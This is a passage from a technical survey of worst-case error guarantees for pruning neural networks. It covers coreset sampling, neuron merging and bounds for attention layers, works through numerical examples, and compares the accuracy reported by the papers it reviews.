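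Other runs turn out worse. In about 9 per cent of runs (0.446³), all three draws miss neuron 4, and the pruned network outputs 0 at (−3.16, 0), where the original outputs 9.5. In another 17 per cent, all three draws pick neuron 4, and the pruned network outputs 0 at the ordinary input (3, 1). The failure probability δ covers runs like these, so with three draws it is at least 26 per cent if the developer accepts an error of at most 5. This probability applies to the random draws made during pruning, and an attacker who obtains a network from a bad run can exploit it every time. With ten draws, the probability of missing neuron 4 falls to 0.03 per cent.

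The 17 per cent also illustrates a drawback of the wider protection. For the same number of draws, the worst-case probabilities produce much larger errors than CoreNet's on the inputs that the device usually receives. At (3, 1), a single draw estimates the output as 23, 7.7, 21.7 or 0, depending on which neuron is drawn, and it gives 0 more than half of the time. CoreNet's single draws were all between 6.25 and 8.33.

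### From each input to all inputs at once

For one fixed input, each draw produces an estimate between 0 and T whose expected value is the true sum. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m draws therefore misses the true sum by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²/T²). This is only the weaker statement from the first section, in which each input has its own small chance of failure.

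The proof uses the fact that inputs can split the neurons in only a limited number of ways, because adding up failure probabilities over infinitely many inputs doesn't work directly. An input x and a threshold split the neurons into those with p · x above the threshold and those below it. In d dimensions, the number of splits that inputs can produce on n neurons grows roughly like n^d, which is far smaller than the 2^n conceivable splits. The VC dimension measures this limit, and for common activation functions it is proportional to d. The number of draws needed to cover all inputs therefore grows with the layer's input dimension, d.

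The theorem of Mussay and colleagues states that if

m ≥ c T (d log T + log(1/δ)) / ε²

for a sufficiently large constant c, then with probability at least 1 − δ the pruned sum is within ε of the original sum for every x with ‖x‖ ≤ β. Here d is the VC dimension. The theorem uses a looser value for T, the sum of the outgoing weights times φ(αβ), where α is the largest norm of any neuron's incoming weights. In the example this gives 26.8 instead of 24.2.

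The factor T in this formula cannot be right in general. If a developer multiplies all outgoing weights by 10 and accepts ten times the error, the same number of draws must suffice, because the probabilities are unchanged and every error is ten times as large. But T/ε² falls to a tenth of its previous value. The mistake probably comes from the theorem's source, a 2016 result by Braverman and colleagues on relative error, where the sum to be approximated is in effect scaled to 1. For absolute error, a standard argument gives a number of draws of order T² (d + log(1/δ)) / ε², which stays the same when the weights and ε are scaled together. With this correction, the method still has a worst-case guarantee, but it may need many more draws than the printed formula gives.

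In their 2020 extension, Mussay and colleagues instead fix the size of the pruned layer first and derive the error from it. They note that starting from the error would be possible but more complicated.

The guarantee also needs the restriction to inputs of norm at most β, which the abstract by Mussay and colleagues leaves out. Without biases, doubling an input doubles the output of both networks and therefore the error. The pruned network from the draws 4, 4, 3 is off by 2.24 at (2.24, −2.24) and by 22.4 at (22.4, −22.4), and an attacker can make the error arbitrarily large by scaling the input up further. No pruned network of this kind can have a finite bound on its absolute error over all of R^d unless it matches the original exactly. The developer therefore has to choose β, and the device has to reject or scale down any input with a larger norm.

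A developer who knows more about the inputs can tighten the scores, since the proof holds for any valid upper bound on a neuron's contribution. If no input number can be negative, negative incoming weights can't increase a neuron's output, so the bound can ignore them. The bound for neuron 4 then falls from 13.4 to 3 × 3.16 = 9.5, and T falls from 24.2 to 20.3. This applies to images and to every layer that follows a ReLU.

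### One sample for a whole layer

The calculation so far concerns a single neuron in the next layer. With a separate sample for each neuron in that layer, one sample might omit neuron 2 while another included it, and the developer could delete only a few connections. The layer version therefore uses one sample for the whole next layer. It scores each neuron j by its largest outgoing weight multiplied by φ(β‖p_j‖), or max over i of w_ij φ(β‖p_j‖), and calculates separate new weights for each neuron i in the next layer.

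Suppose the four-neuron network gets a second output, with outgoing weights 4, 0, 1 and 0. The neurons' largest outgoing weights are then 4, 1, 1 and 3, and the probabilities become 0.38, 0.09, 0.13 and 0.40. Neuron 1 is now almost as likely to survive as neuron 4, because the second output depends on it. The total rises from 24.2 to 33.7, so the layer needs more draws for the same error.

The printed result guarantees the bound for all k neurons of the next layer with the same number of draws as for one. The usual proof needs more draws, because it allows each neuron a failure probability of δ/k, which turns log(1/δ) into log(k/δ). For a thousand neurons, this adds only about 7 to the logarithm. The printed algorithm also uses the largest outgoing weight rather than the largest absolute value, because it assumes positive weights. On a real network, a neuron with only negative outgoing weights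 would get a negative "probability", so the developer has to use absolute values.

Mussay and colleagues handle negative weights in the proof by splitting the sum into a positive and a negative part and bounding the error of each. These errors add up, so allowing ε/2 for each part keeps the total within ε. In the earlier example of a neuron whose positive part is 10 and whose negative part is 9, pruning errors of at most 0.1 and 0.09 keep the difference within 0.19 of the true value. That is an error of up to 19%, since the true value is 1, but the theorem limits the absolute error, so it needs no equivalent of CoreNet's cancellation ratio Δ.

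The 2020 extension applies the method to filters in convolutional networks. Each filter in the current layer produces one value at each position in the image. A filter in the next layer combines these values over a small patch, for example 3 × 3 positions, using a separate weight for each current filter at each position in the patch. The extension treats each pair of a next-layer filter and a patch position as a separate neuron in the next layer, and draws one sample of current filters for all the pairs. With 512 filters in the next layer and 3 × 3 patches, there are 4,608 pairs.

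The same sample then works everywhere in the image, because moving the filter only changes the input x, and the bound holds for every x in the ball. A bound for randomly drawn inputs would not give this so easily, since the patches in one image are neither independent nor all alike. But each position in the 3 × 3 patch has its own error of up to ε, and the nine errors can add up to 9ε. Keeping the total within ε requires an error of at most ε/9 at each position, which takes 81 times as many draws under the formula. The paper does not discuss how these errors add up.

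### Why small relative errors are out of reach

At (2.24, −2.24), the network pruned with the draws 4, 4, 3 outputs 0, while the original outputs 2.24. The absolute error is moderate, but the relative error is 100 per cent. Mussay and colleagues prove that for some ReLU layers, no smaller subset of the neurons can keep the relative error below 100 per cent on every input, whatever new weights the remaining neurons are given.

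A layer of twelve neurons, placed around a circle at angles of 0°, 30°, 60° and so on, shows why. The neuron at angle θ has incoming weights (cos θ, sin θ, 1) and an outgoing weight of 1. An attacker can switch on only that neuron by sending the input (cos θ, sin θ, −0.9). Its sum is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. Its two neighbours get cos 30° − 0.9 = −0.034, and the others get even lower sums, so all eleven output zero and the original network outputs 0.1. If the developer has deleted the neuron at θ, the pruned network outputs 0, and no reweighting can help because every surviving neuron contributes zero. The attacker can single out any of the twelve neurons in this way, so the developer can't delete any of them.

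The same construction works for any number of neurons if the attacker replaces 0.9 with a number closer to 1. Restricting the inputs to a small ball does not help, because shrinking the input shrinks both outputs by the same factor and the relative error stays at 100 per cent.

The theorem only establishes that such layers exist, but they are probably common. Whenever the incoming weight vectors of a layer are linearly independent, for any neuron k there is an input x with p_k · x = 1 and p_j · x = −1 for every other neuron j. Random weight vectors are almost always independent if the layer has no more neurons than inputs, and there is no obvious reason why training would change that. The first layer of LeNet-300-100, for example, has 300 neurons and 784 inputs. If inputs can point in any direction, removing any neuron from a layer with independent weight vectors causes a relative error of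 100 per cent on some input. Real images may never come near these inputs, so a relative bound may still be possible for a narrower set of inputs.

The proof does not apply to absolute error, because an isolated neuron may contribute very little. In the clock example, an input that isolates a neuron must not activate its neighbours, which point in almost the same direction, so it can activate that neuron only weakly. If the input's first two numbers form a vector of length 1, the output is below 1 − cos 30° ≈ 0.13 with twelve neurons and below 0.002 with a hundred. With a hundred neurons, an ε of 0.01 therefore allows the isolated neuron to be removed, while the reweighted remaining neurons compensate for it on inputs that activate many neurons together.

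This method can't compress every layer. Suppose each neuron takes a different input coordinate with weight 1 and has an outgoing weight of 1. An input of length β along one coordinate makes a single neuron contribute β, so deleting that neuron causes an error of β. The theorem still holds, but for any ε below β it requires so many draws that the algorithm almost always keeps every neuron. Absolute error allows real compression only if the layer has many neurons that each contribute little compared with ε, or many that point in similar directions.

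### A relative bound that depends on the weights

Tukan, Mualem and Maalouf (2022), in *Pruning Neural Networks via Coresets and Convex Geometry*, nevertheless prove a relative error bound for ReLU that holds for inputs of any norm. This bound does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the number of neurons their method keeps depends on a property of the weights that can be infinite.

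The property, called the complexity measure μ, compares the neurons that an input leaves silent with the ones it activates:

μ = sup over x of (Σ of |p · x| over the silent neurons) / (Σ of |p · x| over the active neurons).

If μ is small, no input can push most of the neurons far below zero while barely activating the rest. For example, the weight vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) add up to zero, so the positive and negative sums balance for every input and μ is 1. In the four-neuron example, the input (0.01, −1) activates only neuron 1, with a sum of 0.01, while the other three sums total 3 in size. The ratio is 300, and it grows without limit as the input's first coordinate shrinks toward zero, so μ is infinite.

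When μ is finite, the proof can replace ReLU, which outputs zero for negative sums, with the absolute value, which is easier to handle. Neuron p's share of the layer's total output at x is at most (1 + μ) times the ratio |p · x| / Σ_q |q · x|. The algorithm bounds this ratio for every x by treating each neuron's incoming weights as a point in space.

1. It finds the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the points, known as the Löwner ellipsoid. If the points span r dimensions, the same ellipsoid shrunk by a factor of r around its centre fits inside their convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing them.
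2. It takes the 2r endpoints of the shrunken ellipsoid's axes. Each lies inside the hull, so by Carathéodory's theorem it is a weighted average of at most r + 1 of the original points. The algorithm collects these points, at most 2r(r + 1) in total, into a group. For every x, at least one neuron q in the group has |q · x| no smaller than the largest value in the whole layer divided by 2r^1.5.
3. It sets the group aside and repeats the procedure on the remaining neurons, peeling the layer like an onion. A neuron in the i-th group gets the score 2r^1.5 / i. The score can fall with i because each group up to that point contains a neuron that responds at least 1/(2r^1.5) times as strongly to x, so the neuron's share of the total is limited.
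4. It draws m neurons with probability proportional to their scores and reweights them as before.

The theorem states that a number of draws of order

μ r^3.5 log n · (d log(μ r log n) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

keeps the output within a factor of 1 ± ε for every x at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of neurons in the layer.

On the clock, μ is infinite because the attacker can move 0.9 up towards cos 0° = 1, making the isolated neuron's sum as small as desired while the others stay clearly negative. Tukan and colleagues give essentially this example and link it to the one by Mussay and colleagues. They trace the problem to the bias, since the clock's third weight acts like a bias whose input the attacker can set freely. They argue that restricting this freedom makes μ finite. Fixing the third input at 1 does bring μ down to 1 on the clock. But if the third weight is −1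 instead of 1, small inputs activate no neuron, slightly larger ones barely activate a single neuron, and μ is infinite again. It is also infinite for any layer of two or more neurons with linearly independent weight vectors, as it must be if no smaller subset exists.

The guarantee also weakens when outgoing weights have mixed signs. The algorithm then prunes neurons with positive weights separately from those with negative weights, so the relative bound applies to each part but not to their difference. Cancellation between the parts can magnify the error, as it does in CoreNet. For activation functions other than ReLU, the proof needs an extra condition on the inputs.

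The peeling starts only if a layer has at least 2r² neurons. In a smaller layer, every neuron gets the same score and the method samples uniformly. The weight vectors of a 300-neuron layer would therefore have to span at most 12 dimensions for the peeling to start. To get around this, Tukan and colleagues first compress the weight vectors into fewer dimensions, for example with principal component analysis. This is a reasonable way to rank neurons, but the theorem applies to the original weight vectors and does not include the error from compressing them. Their construction is therefore more useful for explaining when a relative error bound is possible than for guaranteeing one in typical layers.

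### Merging similar neurons

Sampling can also be wasteful when neurons are similar, because it does not use that similarity. If a layer contains two identical neurons, for example, the developer can merge them without any error. *TropNNC* (Fotopoulos, Maragos and Misiakos, 2024) merges similar neurons instead of sampling some and deleting the rest. It uses only the weights, and its error bound for a given merger has no failure probability.

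For a single output, the method multiplies each neuron's incoming weights and bias by the size of its outgoing weight. It groups the resulting vectors g_i into clusters, keeping positive and negative outgoing weights apart, and replaces each cluster with one neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of the cluster's vectors. In the four-neuron example, the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (−3, 3). With two clusters, the first three merge into a single neuron with weights (2, 2), and neuron 4 stays separate. The resulting two-neuron network matches the original wherever both inputs are non-negative, so it outputs exactly 8, 6 and 14 at (3, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3). Its largest error in the ball is 2.24, at (2.24, −2.24), the same as for the network from the lucky draws 4, 4, 3.

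The proof uses the fact that Σ ReLU(g_i · x) equals the largest value of v · x over all sums v of subsets of the g_i, because the best choice is to include exactly those with a positive g_i · x. The convex hull of these sums therefore determines the function. If every point in each network's hull is within distance h of the other network's hull, the outputs differ by at most h√(β² + 1) for any input of norm at most β. The 1 accounts for the constant input that the bias multiplies. In the example, h is at most 0.71, which gives a bound of about 2.3, compared with the true maximum difference of 2.24.

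Calculating h exactly is hard for large layers, so the paper derives a simpler bound for a single output,

error ≤ √(β² + 1) · Σ_i min(‖g_i‖, D),

where D is the largest distance from any g_i to the centre of its cluster. In the example D is 0.75 and the bound is 9.9, more than four times the true error. It has the useful property of shrinking to zero when the clusters contain only identical neurons.

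When a network has several outputs, the merged neuron must use one set of incoming weights for all of them, so the weights are a compromise and the bound is looser. Fotopoulos and colleagues also extend the approach to convolutions and to GELU and SiLU, which are smooth functions similar to ReLU. GELU differs from ReLU by at most about 0.17 per neuron and SiLU by at most about 0.28. These differences add a fixed amount to the bound, however similar the neurons are.

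They also go further than the coreset papers by proving a worst-case bound for a whole deep network. In this bound, the error from each layer is multiplied by the norms of the layers after it and also depends on how much the earlier layers can enlarge the input. The theorem assumes compact clusters and a network trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small. The bound contains an unspecified constant raised to the power of the layer's depth, so a developer can see which factors affect the error but cannot calculate the bound from the theorem as stated.

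### Newer bounds, and the gap at attention layers

More recent results often bound something other than the worst-case error, although they sound like worst-case guarantees. El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025), in *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, describe their results as "free of data assumptions". They prove that, for any distribution of inputs of norm at most 1, a sufficiently wide network has a pruned version that keeps roughly a chosen share of the weights in the pruned layers and has a small average squared error. The pruned network depends on the distribution, because the algorithm scores weights by their effect on the average loss, so the guarantee no longer applies if an attacker changes the distribution after pruning. Even under the original distribution, an input with a probability of 1 in 10,000 can have a squared error of up to 10,000 times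 the average.

El Cheairi and colleagues deliberately bound the average error. They call a uniform bound over the unit ball "rather restrictive", since developers usually judge networks by their average loss. They contrast their work with *A Probabilistic Approach to Neural Network Pruning* (2021), which bounds the worst error over the unit ball for random and magnitude pruning. That result assumes that the weights are independent random numbers, which does not hold in general for a trained network. According to El Cheairi and colleagues, it also covers only sublinear pruning, in which the number of deleted weights grows more slowly than the layer. It therefore gives no guarantee for deleting, say, half of a trained network's weights by magnitude.

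The gap is wider for attention layers, the core of modern language models, which combine information from different positions in a text. Tukan and colleagues left them to future work. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) proves a bound for transformers, the networks built from these layers. With high probability, a sufficiently wide random transformer contains a subnetwork whose outputs are within ε of those of a given target transformer. This bound applies to pruning the random transformer, so it does not provide a way to shrink a trained one.

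*GatePrune* (2025) prunes trained attention layers using only their weights. It calculates an importance score for each layer within milliseconds. After it removed 13 of a model's 40 attention layers, the model predicted ordinary text about as well as one pruned with data. However, the score only ranks layers by importance and does not bound the error for every input.

The closest result to a guarantee for trained transformers is a bound in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026). If R contains the weights that pruning removed from a matrix, the matrix's output on an input x changes by exactly Rx, whose length is at most ‖R‖ ‖x‖. The operator norm ‖R‖ is the largest factor by which R can lengthen a vector. The bound involves no probability, and it holds even if the developer used calibration data to choose which weights to remove, provided the surviving weights keep their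 values.

According to the paper, the error falls steadily as the developer keeps more of the largest weights, but the operator norm of the removed weights can rise. Suppose pruning removes a block with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1.01), whose norm is 1.42. If the developer restores the weight that is largest in magnitude, −1.01, the removed block has rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), and its norm rises to 1.62. The developer should therefore recalculate the norm after each change.

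This bound covers only the matrix multiplications, so it gives a worst-case guarantee for each pruned matrix but not for the attention layer as a whole. An attention layer scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of two vectors that both depend on the input, so an error in one vector is scaled by the length of the other. It then turns the scores into attention weights with an exponential function, and where two scores are nearly equal, a small change can shift much of the weight from one position to another. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* measures how errors pass through these nonlinear steps on actual inputs, but does not bound those errors.

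## How much the bound guarantees in a real network

A worst-case guarantee is useful only if ε is small compared with the scores that determine the network's answer. The coreset papers don't report the ε their theorems give for the pruned networks, so the calculations below are illustrative and use an invented layer about the size of the first hidden layer of LeNet-300-100.

### A layer of 300 neurons

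The layer has 300 ReLU neurons without biases, each with incoming weights of norm 1. Their weights into one neuron of the next layer are 0.05 for half of them and −0.05 for the other half. The input is an image of 28 × 28 pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, so its norm is at most √784 = 28. Each neuron therefore contributes at most 0.05 × 28 = 1.4 in absolute value, and the total T is 300 × 1.4 = 420.

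With mixed signs, a single draw estimates the sum as anything from −420 to 420. For one fixed input, Hoeffding's inequality then guarantees an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ 2 T² ln(2/δ) / ε².

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 1.9 million draws. All the scores are equal, so the algorithm would draw each neuron about 6,200 times and remove none. With fewer draws, the algorithm removes neurons, but the bound on the error is much larger.

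| Draws | Neurons kept, on average | Guaranteed error at one input (δ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | 250 |
| 208 | 150 | 95 |
| 1,000 | 289 | 43 |
| 1.9 million | 300 | 1 |

Thirty draws remove about 90 per cent of the neurons and guarantee an error of at most 250. But only 150 neurons can push the sum in either direction, so the sum always lies between −210 and 210. Deleting the whole layer would therefore change it by at most 210, a better guarantee than the one for keeping 29 neurons.

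These figures also apply only to a single input fixed before pruning. Covering every input in the ball requires on the order of T² (d + log(1/δ)) / ε² draws, as explained in the previous section. With 784 input dimensions and ε = 1, that is about 140 million draws, times an unspecified constant.

The developer can reduce T in two ways. Images of handwritten digits are mostly black and typically have a norm of about 9, so a device could reject any image with a norm above 14, which halves T. Pixel values can't be negative, so the developer can also ignore negative incoming weights. If negative weights make up half of each neuron's squared norm, T falls by a further factor of √2. Together, these changes reduce the 1.9 million draws to about 230,000, which is still almost 800 times the number of neurons.

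Part of the remaining gap exists because the bound is loose. Suppose the 300 weight vectors are at right angles to one another, which is roughly true of random vectors in 784 dimensions. No input can then point in the same direction as more than one neuron's weight vector, and the sum is at most 0.05 × 28 × √150 ≈ 17 in size. If 30 draws pick 30 different neurons, 15 of each sign, the algorithm raises their outgoing weights from 0.05 to 0.5. The worst error in the ball is then about 51, a fifth of the guaranteed 250. But deleting the same 270 neurons without reweighting the others causes an error of at most 16, so the reweighting triples the worst-case error in this layer.

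In other layers the bound is fairly tight. If all 300 neurons have the same incoming weights, an input of norm 28 in the direction of those weights makes every draw either 420 or −420, and the average of 30 draws is typically off from the true sum by 77. Pruning the positive and negative neurons separately would remove this error. The scores depend only on the norms of the weights, so the same guarantee has to cover both kinds of layer.

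A wider layer doesn't necessarily help. Mussay and colleagues list activation functions for which a small coreset approximates the average of the neurons' outputs. In an average of n neurons, each outgoing weight is 1/n, so T stays the same as the layer grows. With incoming norms of 1 and images of norm up to 28, about 2,100 draws keep the error at one input within 1, even if the layer has a million neurons. But developers usually initialize weights at a size proportional to 1/√n. If the weights stay near that size during training, T² grows in proportion to n, and so does the required number of draws.

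### Why the number of draws depends on T²

The printed theorem of Mussay and colleagues has a factor of T/ε², while these calculations use T²/ε². The rescaling argument in the previous section showed that the printed factor cannot be right in general, and a layer of two neurons shows that it can give too few draws.

Suppose the two neurons fire on opposite inputs, with incoming weights of norm 1, outgoing weights w and β = 1. Then T = 2w, and each draw picks either neuron with probability 1/2. At the input that fully activates the first neuron, the original output is w. The pruned output is 2w times the share of the m draws that picked this neuron, so its standard deviation is w/√m. Keeping the error within ε with high probability therefore takes at least about w²/ε² draws, or T²/(4ε²). With w = 1,000 and ε = 1, a million draws still leave a standard deviation of 1. The printed formula grows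 only like w log w, so for any constant c it gives too few draws when w is large enough.

The upper bound comes from rescaling. Dividing every contribution by T puts each draw between 0 and 1 and changes the allowed error to ε/T. Standard results for this range then give a number of draws of order (d + log(1/δ)) / (ε/T)², which equals T² (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

A single factor of T is correct for relative error. Tukan and colleagues restate the 2016 theorem by Braverman and colleagues in this form, with each score bounding a neuron's share of the sum, which doesn't change when the weights are rescaled. Each draw's estimate is therefore at most T times the true sum and equals it on average, so its variance is at most T times the square of the sum. The same argument for absolute error gives a number of draws of order TF/ε², where F is the largest value the sum can take. The printed formula is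 therefore about right for layers whose sum never exceeds 1.

Mussay and colleagues print the same formula in their 2020 extension to filters. Anyone who wants to use the theorem should check its statement in the journal version, which appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in December 2022. The choice of formula makes little practical difference in the invented layer, because even the printed one requires about two million draws, multiplied by a constant of at least 1, for an error of 1.

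### The relative bound at the same size

The theorem of Tukan and colleagues requires a number of draws proportional to μ r^3.5 log n, where n is the number of neurons, r is the number of dimensions that their weight vectors span, and μ measures the complexity of those vectors. If the weight vectors of 300 neurons span 300 dimensions, r^3.5 is about 4.7 × 10⁸. Tukan and colleagues report a μ of around 15 for LeNet-300-100, so the product is about 4 × 10¹⁰ before multiplying by the dimension term and dividing by ε².

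The paper's value of μ is hard to interpret because, as the previous section explained, μ is infinite for any layer of two or more neurons with linearly independent weight vectors. The paper doesn't explain where the value comes from. It may describe the weights after compression to fewer dimensions, or it may be the largest ratio a search found, which would only be a lower bound on μ.

The scores are also very loose at this size. The layer has far fewer than the 2r² = 180,000 neurons needed for the peeling, so every neuron gets a score of 2r^1.5, or about 10,400. This score helps to bound a neuron's share of the sum, which can never exceed 1. A developer could replace every score with 1 and reduce the total to 300, but the theorem would still require more than 300/ε² draws, multiplied by a factor for the dimension, so almost every neuron would be kept. With equal scores, the method is in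 practice the same as uniform sampling, the baseline that Mussay and colleagues wanted to beat.

Compressing the weight vectors to 12 dimensions lets the peeling start, but r^3.5 is still about 6,000, or 20 times the number of neurons. After compression, the scores also don't account for inputs at right angles to the 12 retained directions. Every compressed neuron gives zero on such an input, but the real neurons span 288 more directions and may respond strongly to it.

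Tukan and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are much smaller than the theorem requires, and they call such bounds "pessimistic in nature". They also leave μ out of the calculation because it multiplies every score equally and cancels out of the probabilities. That is reasonable for choosing neurons, but without μ the theorem gives no error bound for the networks they produced.

### From one layer to the final scores

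The coreset theorems bound the error only at the next layer, so a developer who wants to bound the error in the final scores has to work out how that error carries through the later layers.

ReLU never enlarges a difference between two sums, but the weights after it can. Let A_k be the largest total of absolute weights into any neuron of layer k. If the sums entering one layer are off by at most E, the sums entering layer k, the next one, inherit an error of at most A_k E. Pruning the neurons in between adds a new error. If pruning adds at most ε_ℓ to the sums entering layer ℓ, then in a network with L layers

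error in each final score ≤ Σ_ℓ ε_ℓ · A_(ℓ+1) ⋯ A_L.

Suppose the 300-neuron layer feeds 100 neurons, which in turn feed the final scores with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. An error of ε in the sum at each of the 100 neurons can change a score by 10ε. A developer who wants every score to stay within 1 of its original value might allow each pruned layer to contribute 0.5. The first layer must then keep its error within 0.05, which takes 400 times as many draws as an error of 1, or about 750 million for one input. In a deeper network, an error that passes through 15 more layers can grow by a factor of about 33,000, even if A_k is only 2 in each of them.

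Each layer also needs its own β, which must cover every input that the pruned earlier layers can produce. If the 300 weight vectors are at right angles to one another, the layer's output has a norm of at most 28. If they all point in the same direction, the norm can reach 28 × √300 ≈ 485. A developer can calculate a safe β for each layer from the weights, but a larger β increases T. With β = 485, each of the 100 neurons in the second layer could output up to 420, so T for a final score is 100 × 0.1 × 420 = 4,200. This is ten times the first layer's T, so keeping the same error requires 100 times as many draws.

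Mussay and colleagues left the composition of layers to future work in 2019, and they still listed a coreset of the full network as future work in their 2020 extension. Yet they claim in the conclusions of both papers that the theory guarantees the trade-off between worst-case accuracy and compression for any test sample. Their theorems do not prove this for a network with several pruned layers.

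Baykal and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole network, but only for inputs drawn at random from D. Relative errors are easier to combine because a factor of 1 ± ε passes unchanged through a ReLU and through any sum of positive terms. CoreNet's cancellation ratios account for the remaining sums.

### What a bound on the scores says about the answer

Suppose a developer has a bound ε on the error of every final score, for every input in X. As the first section explained, the pruned network then gives the same answer as the original wherever the original's margin exceeds 2ε. If the margin is 2ε or less, the bound can't rule out a different answer, though the answer may still be the same.

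The rule also applies to whole regions. If the original network is correct with a margin above 2ε at every input within distance r of x, and all these inputs lie in X, the pruned network is also correct on all of them. The developer doesn't need to run adversarial attacks on the pruned network to establish its robustness there.

The two-pixel network from the first section, which reports the brighter pixel, shows how much robustness the rule can preserve. At (0.6, 0.4), its margin, the "left" score minus the "right" score, is 1.0. Near this input, the margin is 7 times the left pixel minus 8 times the right one, so it changes by at most √(7² + 8²) ≈ 10.6 per unit of distance. The original network therefore answers "left" for any change to the input shorter than 1.0/10.6 ≈ 0.094. If pruning shifts each score by at most 0.1, it can lower the margin by at most 0.2. The pruned network is then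 certain to answer "left" while the original margin stays above 0.2, which holds for changes shorter than 0.8/10.6 ≈ 0.075.

If the sums of the 300-neuron layer are the final scores, the guarantee is too weak to confirm any answer once 90 per cent of the neurons are removed. An error bound of 250 requires a margin above 500, but the scores lie between −210 and 210, so no margin can exceed 420. To confirm answers with a margin of 20, a developer would need an ε below 10, which takes almost 19,000 draws even for one fixed input. The algorithm would again keep all 300 neurons.

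Baykal and colleagues use the margin to bound how often the pruned network misclassifies new ordinary inputs. In their result, this error rate is at most the share of sample inputs on which the original network's margin is γ or less, plus a correction. Leaving out the unspecified constant and logarithms, the correction is

√( max‖f(x)‖² · L² · Σ_ℓ (Δ̂_ℓ ⋯ Δ̂_L)² T_ℓ / (γ² n) ),

where n is the number of sample inputs and T_ℓ here is the sum of the sensitivities of all weights into layer ℓ. For LeNet-300-100, where each Δ̂ is at least 220, MNIST's 60,000 training images give a correction of more than two million. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is empty for this network.

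### What fine-tuning does to the guarantee

The coreset theorems no longer apply after fine-tuning, and even small changes to the surviving weights can add a lot to the error bound. Suppose 29 neurons survive in the 300-neuron layer, each with an outgoing weight of about 0.5. If fine-tuning shifts each neuron's incoming weights by a vector of length 0.1, then for an input of length 28, each neuron's contribution can change by up to 0.5 × 0.1 × 28 = 1.4, or about 41 for all 29 neurons. The developer can add 41 to the old bound, but that bound was already too large to be useful.

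Fine-tuning may well reduce the actual error on ordinary images. But it usually trains the pruned network to predict correct labels, which doesn't require it to stay close to the original network on inputs missing from the training data. Fine-tuning also makes the final weights depend on data, even if the pruning algorithm selected neurons without using data.

Mussay and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned the network after pruning each layer, so by the second layer the algorithm was approximating an altered network. The theorems, even combined, therefore don't bound the difference between the final network and the original, and a developer who wants a guarantee has to compute it for the finished network.

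### What the experiments measured

The coreset papers report high compression with little loss of accuracy. All the results in the table were measured after fine-tuning. For Tukan and colleagues, the first error rate after pruning is the best of five runs, and the average is in brackets.

| Network and data | Method | Parameters removed | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
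| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | Mussay and colleagues, 2019 | 90% | 2.16% | 2.03% |
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | Tukan and colleagues | 90% | 2.07% | 1.98% (2.02%) |
| VGG-16, dense layers only, CIFAR-10 | Mussay and colleagues, 2019 | 75% | 8.95% | 8.16% |
| VGG-16, dense layers only, CIFAR-10 | Tukan and colleagues | 90% | 5.9% | 5.9% (6.2%) |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Mussay and colleagues, 2020 | 88% | 6.33% | 6.02% |
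| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | Tukan and colleagues | 88% | 6.33% | 5.85% (6.03%) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Mussay and colleagues, 2020 | 62% | 23.87% | 25.11% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Tukan and colleagues | 62% | 23.78% | 24.87% (25.07%) |

In their abstract, Tukan and colleagues report a loss of accuracy of 1.09 percentage points on ResNet-50, a large image classifier. That is the best of five runs, and the average loss is 1.29 points. Their average error rate is 25.07 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, which is almost the same as the 25.11 per cent that Mussay and colleagues report. The averages on VGG-19 are also nearly identical, so these results don't establish that the newer method is more accurate.

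Accuracy after fine-tuning is weak evidence about the pruning itself. In the 2020 paper, Mussay and colleagues accept that the same small network could reach similar accuracy if trained from scratch. They claim that pruning saves time, and their plots do show that the pruned networks recover faster than randomly initialised ones. For VGG-19, they took the layer sizes from an existing compressed network, so this experiment doesn't test whether the theorem gives suitable sizes.

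The tests without fine-tuning are more informative. The 2019 paper approximates a single neuron's sum, using layers of 1,000 neurons with random weights and the trained first layer of LeNet-300-100. On MNIST test images, the coreset had a lower average error than uniform sampling at every size tried. It also did better than keeping the neurons with the largest norms. On LeNet-200-105, a similar network, the coreset had a lower average error than CoreNet, especially at high compression.

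Before fine-tuning, networks pruned with coresets were also more accurate than uniformly sampled ones. Fine-tuning them took about one pass through the training data, compared with nearly two for the uniformly sampled networks. Mussay and colleagues could bring the coreset networks back to 98 per cent accuracy at any compression rate, but couldn't do this for the uniformly sampled networks at high rates. These results are good evidence that the scores pick useful neurons, at least when the neurons' norms differ. The two methods are identical in the invented layer, where all the norms are equal.

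Tukan and colleagues compared their method with the earlier coreset on one LeNet neuron, using 1,000 inputs. The earlier coreset had the smaller average error when very few neurons remained, but their method had the smaller error with larger samples.

These errors are averages, so they can hide rare failures. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, an error of 100 on one image adds only 0.01 to the average. Mussay and colleagues cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that a pruned network can match the original's average accuracy while behaving very differently on particular groups of inputs. They state that their own method "does not suffer such a degradation" because its bound holds for any input. But a bound this loose can't exclude such failures, and the paper reports no results for individual classes.

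None of the three papers on coresets of neurons reports an attack on a pruned network or a search for inputs with a large approximation error. When Tukan and colleagues say that they test the robustness of their method, they mean that they try it on both neurons and filters. Mussay and colleagues mention adversarial inputs in the abstracts of both their papers, but they support their claims about such inputs only with theory. The experiments don't show whether a network pruned with these coresets withstands attacks better than one pruned from data.

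## Accuracy of pruned networks under attack, and pruning that prepares for attack

The coreset papers discuss attackers but don't test their networks under attack. Other researchers have tested pruned image classifiers this way, and some have used attacked images to choose which weights to keep. The experiments below, from 2020 to 2024, show how much accuracy under attack a network can lose while its ordinary test accuracy holds steady. They also partly test whether pruning based on data makes this loss worse.

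### How researchers measure adversarial accuracy

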